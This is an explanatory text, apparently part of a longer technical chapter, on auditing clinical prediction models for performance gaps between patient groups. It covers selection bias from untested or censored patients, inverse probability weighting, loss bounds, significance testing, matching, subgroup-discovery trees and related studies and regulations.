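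Suppose a heart condition has a form that shows on an electrocardiogram (ECG) and one that does not. The invisible form affects 5% of patients, whether their ECG is normal or abnormal. The visible form affects another 25% of patients with an abnormal ECG and nobody with a normal one. Doctors test 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG, whether or not they have the condition. Among patients with a normal ECG, doctors test 60% of those with the invisible form, because of their pain or blood results, but only 5% of those without it.

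| Share with the condition | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 5% | 30% |
| Tested patients | 39% | 30% |
| Untested patients | 2% | 30% |

A model trained on tested patients learns to predict higher risk for patients with a normal ECG than for those with an abnormal one. This ranking is correct for tested patients, because a doctor who orders an invasive test despite a normal ECG usually has a good reason. But it is backward for untested patients, whom an early-warning model is supposed to help.

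Weights based on the ECG cannot fix this. Every tested patient with a normal ECG would get the same weight, so 39% of them would still appear ill. Weights based on everything the doctor knew would count the ill patients 1/0.6 times and the others 1/0.05 times, which brings the rate back to 5%. Schubert and colleagues found the same in a simulation in which 70% of cases could not be detected from the model's input. Among untested patients, the AUROC was 0.378 both without weights and with weights based on that input. Weights based on the true testing probabilities raised it to 0.638, as did training without weights on only the detectable form of the disease.

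The researchers then fine-tuned three ECG models on real emergency-department visits. The label was whether the patient received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. It was known only for the 2,437 visits followed by cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. In catheterized patients, the models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. In 65,854 visits with neither catheterization nor a stress test, the same models predicted major cardiac events over the next 30 days worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.381 to 0.478.

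The two figures measure different outcomes, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of selection. Cardiac events are also an imperfect sign of a missed diagnosis. But a change of outcome alone would more likely weaken a ranking than reverse it.

A second experiment changed the training label. Using a Chinese dataset in which every patient's coronary arteries had been examined, the team trained one model for each type of acute coronary disease and applied each to the untested American patients. The models for three types of heart attack had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709. The model for unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUROC of 0.310, and a model trained on all types together had an AUROC of 0.517.

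The result for unstable angina has another possible explanation. Nearly a quarter of the ECGs that its model learned to score low came from patients with heart attacks, so the model may have learned to give heart attacks low scores. Among catheterized patients, the model also tended to score those with cardiac events lower than those without, with an AUROC of 0.402.

Schubert and colleagues did not compare demographic groups. But if doctors refer one group for catheterization less often, more of its patients are in the untested population where these models failed. The researchers recommend either choosing a label that can be inferred from the inputs or adding symptoms and blood tests to the inputs. They also recommend evaluating the model in patients whom doctors did not test.

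### Patients who leave follow-up

Survival data record the time until an event such as death. A patient is censored if follow-up ends first, perhaps because the patient moved away or the study closed. As with testing, developers can count these patients as event-free, leave them out or use weights.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die in the first year after a diagnosis and another 100 would die in the second, so the two-year risk is 20%. At the end of the first year, 40% of the 900 survivors leave follow-up for reasons unrelated to their health. Of the 540 who remain, 60 die in the second year.

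- Counting those who left as survivors gives a risk of 160/1,000 = 16%.
- Leaving them out gives 160/640 = 25%, because the early deaths all stay in the data while many survivors disappear.
- Weighting the 540 patients by 1/0.6 gives (100 + 60/0.6)/1,000 = 20%.

If nobody leaves another group with the same risk, every method gives an estimate of 20% for that group. The first group's estimated risk would be too low or too high, depending on how the developer treats missing outcomes.

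The weights in the last line are inverse probability of censoring weights. For a prediction of whether a patient will die by a fixed time, the weighted loss is

(1/n) × Σ Dᵢ × lossᵢ / G(tᵢ)

where D is 1 if the outcome at that time is known, tᵢ is the time of death or the end of the prediction period, whichever comes first, and G(t) is the probability of still being in follow-up at time t. Of the patients whose outcome becomes known at time t, a share G(t) is still there to be counted. The average of D/G is therefore 1, and the weighted loss is right on average.

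Without weights, the average over known outcomes instead tends toward

Σ G(tᵢ) × lossᵢ / Σ G(tᵢ)

with both sums over all patients. This equals the true average only if the loss is unrelated to G, and it usually is related, because early deaths have a higher G than long survival. In the example, a model that correctly gives everyone a 20% risk has a true Brier score of 0.16 but appears to score 0.19, and training would push its predictions toward 25%. Weighting works if G accounts for whatever links leaving to risk. If the sickest patients leave to be cared for elsewhere and the records don't show who they are, the weighted loss is biased too.

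Wang and Sun (2022), in *SurvTRACE*, apply the same principle to competing events, where one event prevents doctors from observing another. Their unweighted loss counts only the event that occurred, so it favors common events. They divide each loss by the estimated probability of that event, and prove that the weighted loss is unbiased. Among 476,746 patients in an American cancer registry, weighting raised concordance for heart disease, the rarer event, from 0.789 to 0.797 at the earliest time point. The gain was small, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.006. The study did not compare patient groups.

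Auditors have often avoided censoring by turning survival into a yes-or-no outcome at a fixed time. Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues (2022) warn in *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis* that this usually makes a model look better than it is, unless doctors' decisions concern exactly that time. They took 29 survival datasets and degraded the data for one group by scrambling its inputs or removing its patients. Both kinds of damage showed up in ranking measures and in a Brier score with censoring weights, but not reliably in one common calibration test.

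The usual ranking measure for survival is the concordance index, the probability that the patient who has the event first also has the higher predicted risk. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, published in June, split it by group:

xCI(a, b) = P(score of i > score of j | i has the event before j, i in group a, j in group b)

The ordinary concordance index is provably a weighted average of the concordance values for all pairs of groups. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the patient who has the event first scores one unit higher on average, which gives a concordance of 0.76. If a flaw lowers every score in group B by 0.4, concordance within each group stays at 0.76. But the model correctly ranks a patient from B who has the event before one from A only 66% of the time, compared with 84% when the patient from A has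 it first. If a clinic offers preventive care to the patients with the highest scores, the flaw gives group B fewer places, and checking concordance within each group would not reveal this.

Censoring also affects this measure, because an auditor can compare two patients only if the earlier event was observed. Late events are more likely to go unobserved, especially in a group with poor follow-up, so Wang and colleagues use censoring weights to estimate the index. They report that in cardiovascular risk models, the index detected biases that existing measures missed. A difference like the one between the 66% and the 84% is not always a flaw, because even accurate scores can produce one when groups have different true risks.

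### Outcomes that treatment prevented anyone from seeing

After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient dies and nobody learns whether recovery was possible. Counting these deaths as failures to recover trains a model to predict when doctors withdraw support. If doctors withdraw it earlier in one group, that group's patients would appear less likely to recover, and the low predictions could lead to more withdrawals.

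Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 such patients at one center. For 1,429 of them, the outcome was unknown because life support was withdrawn or another terminal event occurred. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left the hospital alive if treatment had continued.

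The team compared models trained only on known outcomes with models that also learned from the experts' estimates. The last column is the average distance from those estimates.

| Neural network | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate use of experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
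| Strong use of experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

All three models have almost the same AUROC, but families would receive very different predictions from them. For patients with hidden outcomes, the first model's predictions differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points. It had been trained on patients of whom 68% recovered, whereas doctors had often stopped treating the patients with hidden outcomes because they expected a poor result.

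The third model is not clearly better. Giving every patient with a known outcome a 68% chance of recovery would produce a Brier score of 0.22, much better than the model's 0.407. The model's agreement with the experts doesn't show that it is accurate either, since experts may share the pessimism that led to withdrawal. The study shows how much the handling of missing outcomes matters, but it did not compare demographic groups, so it can't show which groups are harmed.

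Inverse probability weighting is hard to justify here because the decision to withdraw support depends on the same judgment about recovery that the model is supposed to provide. Shen and colleagues note that the decision may also depend on bedside factors that nobody recorded. If doctors almost always withdraw support from a certain kind of patient, the few who stay on support would also need very large weights.

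### Bounding the loss

When a developer cannot estimate the target loss, it may still be possible to say how bad it could be. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, consider a hospital that wants to know how its model would perform in the whole country. Some traits affect who comes to the hospital, such as age and income, and national data show how they are distributed together. Others, such as disability, also affect selection, but the developer knows only their national averages and variances. The bound is

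target loss ≤ average over hospital patients of (w × φ × loss)

The weight w corrects for the first set of traits in the ordinary way, and the factor φ takes the worst case over the second set. For a patient with inputs x and outcome y, φ is calculated among hospital patients with the same values for the first set. It is the highest frequency of that combination of x and y at any value of the second set, divided by the combination's overall frequency. Suppose a combination occurs in 10% of patients without a disability and 30% of those with one, and a fifth of patients have a disability. The overall frequency is 14%, so φ is 30/14, which multiplies the model's loss on such a patient by about 2.1.

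Liu and colleagues tested the bound on 19 health outcomes, using data on 255,612 Americans from the All of Us research database and simulating which of them would end up in a hospital's data. The bound was at least as high as the true loss in 97% of prediction tasks. The best alternative, ordinary weighting by the known traits, was at least as high in 82%, although it aims to estimate the loss, not exceed it. The bound was usually fairly close, exceeding the true log loss by 0.06 on average, but in 5% of cases it exceeded it by 0.17 or more. For comparison, predicting 5% for everyone when 5% have a disease gives a log loss of only 0.20.

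The bound can fail when the sample is small or when selection is so strong that some kinds of people hardly appear in the hospital's data. It also assumes that the traits in the two sets fully explain selection and that the hospital recorded all of them, though national data on them may be incomplete. The bound therefore fails, as weighting does, when selection depends on a doctor's unrecorded suspicion.

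To bound the performance gap between two groups, the developer needs an upper bound for one group and a lower bound for the other, because subtracting one upper bound from another does not limit the difference. The same method gives the lower bound by using the lowest frequency instead of the highest. Because this combines two worst cases, the range may be too wide to show which group the model serves better.

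Where a test is safe and cheap, a hospital can avoid these assumptions by testing a random sample of the patients whom doctors would otherwise leave untested. The probability of testing is then known and doesn't depend on hidden information. If the hospital tests 5% of these patients, each tested patient counts 20 times in the estimate, so a small group would need a higher testing rate to give a stable estimate. Random testing would be hard to justify for an invasive procedure such as cardiac catheterization, and later events such as heart attacks and deaths may be the only evidence about the patients whom doctors sent home.

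## Tracing a performance gap to its source

Most of the causes described so far, from a wrong slope to a flawed label, can produce the same gap between two groups. To rule some of them out, an auditor can start with checks that need only scores and outcomes, then retrain the model only if a gap remains. Suppose a hospital tests the sepsis alert in four patient groups. The alert catches 84% of septic patients in the best-served group and 76% in the worst-served, a gap of 8 percentage points.

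### Is the gap larger than chance?

Even if the alert worked equally well in all four groups, the measured gap would almost never be zero. Each group's measured sensitivity is its true sensitivity plus a sampling error, and subtracting the lowest value from the highest picks out the most extreme errors. The gap can't be negative, so averaging it over many audits wouldn't bring it to zero.

If the true sensitivity is 80% everywhere and each group has 100 septic patients, each group's measured sensitivity has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. Two such groups differ by 4.5 points on average. The average gap between the best and worst groups is 8.2 points with four groups and 12.3 with ten. The hospital's gap of 8 points is about what chance alone would produce among four groups.

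Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that six measures of differences between groups all overstate the true differences. For the variance between groups, they derived the size of the error:

expected variance of measured values = true variance + average squared standard error

Subtracting the last term corrects the estimate. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, needs a second correction because each resample adds new sampling error to the error already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true performance. The 95% bootstrap intervals never included the true variance of zero, even after the first correction. With both corrections, they included it 99.7% of the time. On the census income data, differences in true positive rates by race and age looked significant before the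 corrections but not after.

Lotfinia and colleagues used another approach in their study of 133 imaging models. They resampled the test patients and calculated how far each group's result moved from its original value. The largest movement minus the smallest is a gap that chance alone could produce, because subtracting the original values removes any real difference between groups. The p-value is

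p = (1 + number of resamples with a chance gap at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of resamples)

If 490 of 1,000 resamples of the sepsis data showed a gap of 8 points or more by chance, the p-value would be 0.49. This result would not show that the alert treats the groups equally, because with only 100 septic patients per group, a gap would need to be about 14.5 points to be statistically significant.

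The auditor has to resample patients rather than single images or visits. Suppose 400 septic visits come from 100 patients with four visits each, and the alert either catches all of a patient's visits or misses them all. The data then contain only 100 independent results, so the standard error is 4 points rather than the 2 points that 400 independent visits would give. In the chest X-ray models of Lotfinia and colleagues, resampling patients instead of counting images separately typically made the gap expected by chance 2.1 times as large for false positives, 1.4 times as large for sensitivity and 1.2 times as large for AUROC.

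An audit that makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons, which guards against even one false alarm but misses many real gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Lotfinia and colleagues used, instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it reports. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and reports that gap and all those ranked before it. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.038 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the method reports four gaps, while Bonferroni would report one.

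Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, present software for such tests and warn that the performance measure must also allow a fair comparison between groups with different outcome rates. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *One Size Fits None*, show why with their model for predicting deaths in intensive care. The area under its precision-recall curve, which summarizes positive predictive value across thresholds, was 0.62 for White, 0.45 for Black and 0.77 for Hispanic patients. On this measure, a random ranking scores about the same as the death rate. Only 9% of Black patients died, compared with 13% overall, so part of their lower score reflects their lower death rate. The difference between White and Black patients was significant. The difference between Hispanic and White patients was almost as large but not significant, and Hispanic patients made up only 3% of the data.

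### Ranking, calibration or threshold

Suppose the hospital adds several years of records and the 8-point gap turns out to be real. The auditor next compares the groups on AUROC and on the share of patients with sepsis at each score. The score is not a probability, so the auditor checks whether a score of 20, for example, corresponds to the same risk in every group.

If the AUROC is equal in two groups but the same score corresponds to different risks, one group's scores are shifted relative to the other's. An omitted input, a missing interaction or label errors that differ between groups could cause this. If the labels are sound, recalibration can correct the shift, but it doesn't reveal the cause.

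If the AUROC is equal across groups and the same score means the same risk in each group, the performance gap comes from applying one threshold to groups with different distributions of risk. The model may then need no repair, although some cases in one group could still be missing from the labels.

A lower AUROC in one group suggests a poor fit, too little data or less informative inputs. It can also occur when patients in that group have more similar risks. Suppose 30% of patients in each of two groups have sepsis, and a model gives every patient the correct risk. In group A, half the patients have a risk of 10% and half a risk of 50%. In group B, half have a risk of 20% and half a risk of 40%. The AUROC is 0.74 in A and 0.62 in B, although no model with the same inputs could do better in either group.

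### Matching patients

Groups often differ in age, illness and where they receive care. Suppose the alert catches 88% of septic patients under 60 and 72% of older ones in both group A and group B. If 75% of group A's septic patients are under 60 but only 25% of group B's are, the alert's sensitivity is 84% for group A and 76% for group B. The gap disappears when the auditor compares patients of similar age.

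Lotfinia and colleagues found a similar effect for insurance. Patients aged 60 or older contributed 81% of the X-rays from people with Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, and 32% of those from people with private insurance. The false positive gap between insurance groups was significant in 116 of 117 chest X-ray models when the team compared the groups within each hospital, but in 18 when it compared them within age bands at each hospital. Part of this drop is due to the smaller groups, which raised the typical gap expected by chance from 2.0 to 5.4 percentage points. The measured gap also fell, from 8.9 to 6.3 points. The false positive gap between races was more persistent and remained significant in 88 models after the team matched on hospital, X-ray view and age band together.

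If matching removes a gap, differences in the mix of patients probably explain it. But the auditor still doesn't know why the model does worse for, say, older patients, and group B still has more missed cases.

Matching on severity can also hide a harm. If poor access to care makes one group arrive later and sicker, comparing only equally sick patients removes the part of the gap that late arrival causes. A severity score that treats missing laboratory results as normal may also make patients whom doctors test less often look healthier than they are.

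### Retraining the model

The remaining checks change one part of the model at a time. A hospital that buys its software usually needs the developer's help to run them.

| Change | If the gap changes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| More patients of the same kind, as in a learning curve | A narrower gap points to variance from a small sample | A wrong assumption, uninformative inputs or flawed labels could remain |
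| A more flexible model | A narrower gap suggests that the old model's assumptions fitted one group badly | The inputs or labels may be at fault, or the group may be too small for the new model |
| New random seeds | Large changes point to underspecification | The cause is probably common to all the runs, such as the data, labels or architecture |
| A different label | The errors of at least one label differ between the groups | Both labels may contain the same error |

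The seed check should come first, because the variation between seeds shows how large a change must be to distinguish it from random variation. If the gap ranges from 3 to 11 points across ten seeds, a drop from 8 to 5 points after one run with a new type of model is weak evidence that the new model reduced the gap. The auditor should train each version with several seeds and test all of them on the same patients. The report should include each group's results, since a gap can also narrow because performance fell for the better-served group.

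For the sepsis alert, the hospital could repeat the audit with each of the three definitions of sepsis that Dutta and colleagues compared. If the gap appeared under only one definition, that definition's labeling rule would be a likely cause. Similar results under all three would be less informative if all three miss patients whom nobody tested or treated. Reviewing a sample of cases would provide better evidence. Roller and colleagues studied a German emergency department where a manual check found that about 30% of recorded urgency ratings were wrong.

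### Searching for badly served subgroups

An audit by race, sex and age can miss a group that the model serves badly if no one thought to check it. A regression tree can search for such groups by using the model's accuracy for each patient as the outcome and the patient's traits as inputs. It splits the patients at the trait and cut-off that best separate high from low accuracy, then splits each part again. Each final part, or leaf, is a subgroup with a short description.

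Smith, Holder and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting algorithmic bias in medical-AI models using conformal trees*, applied this idea to a sepsis model at two Atlanta hospitals, using 10,274 intensive-care stays at Grady Memorial Hospital and 69,232 at Emory University Hospital. They calculated an interval for the accuracy in each leaf of the tree and reported a problem only if one leaf's interval lay entirely below the others. In simulated data with no region of poor performance, the method gave a false positive in at most 1.6% of runs.

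At Grady, the method found that the model performed worse for ventilated patients under 45 who lived more than 3.35 miles from the hospital. Race and sex did not define this subgroup, although within it the model was less accurate for men on average. At Emory, the intervals overlapped and the method reported no subgroup.

The Grady finding is best treated as a lead for further study. The team required only 80% confidence, although this subgroup also passed at 90%. The 3.35-mile cut-off happened to fit these patients best. The audit also covered only patients who had sepsis at some point, so it could not find a group with many false alarms among patients who never had it.

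Ordinary regression trees have a known weakness, which is that they favor traits with many possible cut-offs, such as age, because one of them is likely to fit well by chance. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, published in August 2026, avoids this by choosing the trait before the cut-off. For each trait it calculates

T = max over z of |share of actual deaths with trait ≤ z − share of predicted deaths with trait ≤ z|

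If patients aged 60 or under account for 20% of actual deaths but 30% of predicted deaths, the difference at age 60 is 0.10. The computer shuffles the outcomes and predictions together among patients 500 times to see how large the test statistic T becomes by chance. The tree splits the group only if the result is significant after correcting for the number of traits. Doubling every predicted risk would not change the shares, so the tree finds only errors that differ between patients.

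The study tested the method on 30,510 heart attack patients from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs in the early 1990s. Six models predicted death within 30 days, with AUROCs from about 0.78 to 0.82, and were generally well calibrated overall. But the most detailed logistic regression underestimated risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had a long time to relief after treatment and no earlier cardiovascular disease. It overestimated risk for 5,993 American patients without signs of severe heart failure. Simpler models tended to have larger errors in their subgroups.

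The subgroups depended on the performance measure. Trees for calibration, sensitivity and positive predictive value all tended to use age, sex, blood pressure and a grade of heart failure. Calibration trees also regularly used country and the location of the heart attack, while some trees for positive predictive value used height and previous heart attacks.

A performance gap can appear in one measure and not another because the measures respond to different things. If a model predicts every patient's risk correctly, but most older patients are above the threshold and most younger ones are below it, sensitivity differs by age and calibration does not. If a model predicts a 2% risk for patients whose true risk is 4%, calibration is poor, but correcting it changes no decisions at a threshold of 10%. The auditor should choose the measure that reflects the harm of concern before looking for the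 source of a gap.

Searching many possible subgroups also exaggerates the errors in those selected. The GUSTO-I study kept a fifth of its patients out of the search and found mostly the same pattern of errors in them, especially in subgroups of at least 50 people. The study still describes the estimates as exploratory.

The traits that explain a model's errors are often not recorded with the images. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups images by similarity. For a model that recognized enlarged hearts in a Stanford collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 groups found this way, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded traits.

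The method exaggerates this contrast because it used the model's own predictions to form the groups. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model classified almost every image as positive, giving a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. Any group made up mostly of images classified as positive would show this pattern. The lowest-accuracy group was also the only one with a significantly different AUROC, and selecting images with similar scores tends to lower AUROC.

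Gaps between other groups may come from something the records don't contain. Sensitivity differed by 24 percentage points between two groups with many support devices, such as tubes, and no recorded trait explained the gap. One of the two estimates had a margin of error of 18 points, so the gap may be much smaller.

### Images with a known source of bias

Researchers can test an audit method or a remedy more directly if they create the bias themselves. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023) generated 2,002 artificial brain scans, half of them with a small deformation that represented a disease. They divided the scans into two groups, with the disease present in 70% of group A and 30% of group B. In one version of the data, the groups otherwise looked alike. In another, every scan in group A also had a second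 deformation next to the diseased region, which a network could use as a shortcut.

The table shows results for group A, then group B. Reweighting made disease equally common in both groups during training by giving more weight to healthy scans in A and diseased scans in B.

| Data and training | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut, one network | 85.2%, 84.4% | 85.4%, 86.5% | 15.3%, 16.4% |
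| Shortcut, one network | 88.2%, 87.2% | 93.9%, 73.5% | 26.8%, 7.8% |
| Shortcut, one network with reweighting | 84.7%, 84.0% | 84.3%, 84.7% | 14.4%, 16.3% |
| No shortcut, separate networks | 88.2%, 87.0% | 93.4%, 70.6% | 25.6%, 6.9% |

The shortcut created large performance gaps, and reweighting almost removed them. But training a separate network for each group, a method meant to reduce bias, created equally large gaps in data without the shortcut. Group A's network learned from mostly diseased scans and classified more scans as positive, while group B's network did the opposite.

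An auditor who saw only the error rates could hardly tell the network that uses the shortcut from the separate networks. The gap has a similar cause in both cases, because the shortcut network can infer a group's disease rate from the second deformation, while a separate network can learn it from a training set containing only that group. Using the disease rate raised accuracy in both groups, and reweighting removed that gain. Whether the gap is a fault depends on whether the difference in disease rates is real and will hold where the hospital uses the model.

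A third remedy, which trained the network not to encode group membership, was less effective. The network's internal features no longer predicted the group better than chance, but the sensitivity gap was still about 12 percentage points larger than without the shortcut. On data with no shortcut, the remedy lowered average accuracy from 84.8% to 79.3%.

Stanley and colleagues also mapped which parts of the scans influenced the network, and the maps highlighted the second deformation when the network had used it. The researchers knew where to look, but an auditor of real scans usually doesn't. Real images also contain many overlapping sources of bias, so a remedy that works against a single artificial one may fail in a hospital.

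### The dispute over underdiagnosis

A model underdiagnoses a patient if it reports no finding when there is one. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, 2021) started a long argument over such errors. The models in the study missed findings more often in patients who were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the US public program for people with low incomes.

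Lotfinia and colleagues summarize the objections to comparing a model's performance across groups. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that differences in disease rates and label quality make these comparisons hard to interpret. Label errors, for example, can make a model look worse in one group even when it is equally accurate in all of them. Mukherjee and colleagues argued that researchers must account for confounding factors before attributing a performance difference to group membership. Glocker and colleagues resampled the test sets to account for differences in group size, age and disease rates, which reduced some of the gaps in error rates.

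Later results suggest that the shared threshold also contributes to the gap. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have less overdiagnosis, as happens when a group's scores are shifted up or down. The underdiagnosis rates of women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points.

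Evidence that models miss more findings in particular racial groups is weaker when researchers compare patients within one hospital. In Lotfinia and colleagues' analyses matched by hospital, view or age, the race gap in sensitivity was significant in at most 6 of 117 models, although the tests could easily have missed real gaps. Which group has the lower sensitivity also varies. Among Stanford patients, most of their models had the lowest sensitivity for Black patients, but Bissoto and colleagues' heart model had a higher sensitivity for Black patients (60%) than for White patients (43%) at the same hospital.

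Confounding probably explains part of the original result, which changes the likely remedy. But the errors are harmful either way. A patient whose disease the model misses because of age or the X-ray angle still goes without a diagnosis.

### What the same data cannot show

No check on the original records can reveal every label error. Suppose that 6% of women in one hospital have a disease and doctors diagnose every case. In another hospital, 10% have it, but doctors diagnose only 60% of cases, and which cases they miss is unrelated to anything in the records. Both hospitals would record the disease in 6% of women, and their data could be identical, so every model and every audit would give the same results in both. Paulus and Kent conclude that recognizing this kind of bias requires outside knowledge of how the data were produced. Corrections for missing outcomes also depend on such knowledge.

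Claims about discrimination have the same problem. Paulus and Kent describe a causal standard of fairness, under which otherwise similar people should not be treated differently because of a protected trait such as race. They note that observational data can establish a violation only with assumptions that nobody can verify. A gap that remains after matching patients might reflect race itself or an unrecorded difference between them.

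Some hospitals don't record race but estimate it from other information. If two equally large groups have sensitivities of 80% and 60%, and 10% of each is randomly misclassified as the other, the measured sensitivities are 78% and 62%, which shrinks the gap from 20 to 16 points. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) derives a formula for such errors and uses it to give a plausible range for the true gap. The range depends on two quantities the auditor must choose.

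Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, add that several causes can act at once and that many confounding factors are unobservable. Counting published examples does not solve either problem. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, attributes 38% of the instances of bias it found to data representation, 21% to algorithm design and 19% to labels. These percentages measure how often researchers reported each source, and the review warns against reading them as shares of the harm.

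### Guidelines and laws

Reporting guidelines ask for some of these checks but have no legal force of their own. According to Bissoto and colleagues, TRIPOD+AI emphasizes detailed subgroup analyses, while PROBAST+AI and FUTURE-AI call for systematic assessments of bias. Bissoto and colleagues also cite a review of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which fewer than 4% reported race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% reported age subgroups. In the United States, a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts, starting by May 2025, to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule covers the sepsis alert because it uses age. Roller and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires the instructions for high-risk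 systems to include, when appropriate, their performance for specific groups. This requirement does not apply to AI in medical devices before August 2027. Neither law sets a maximum acceptable gap in performance between groups.
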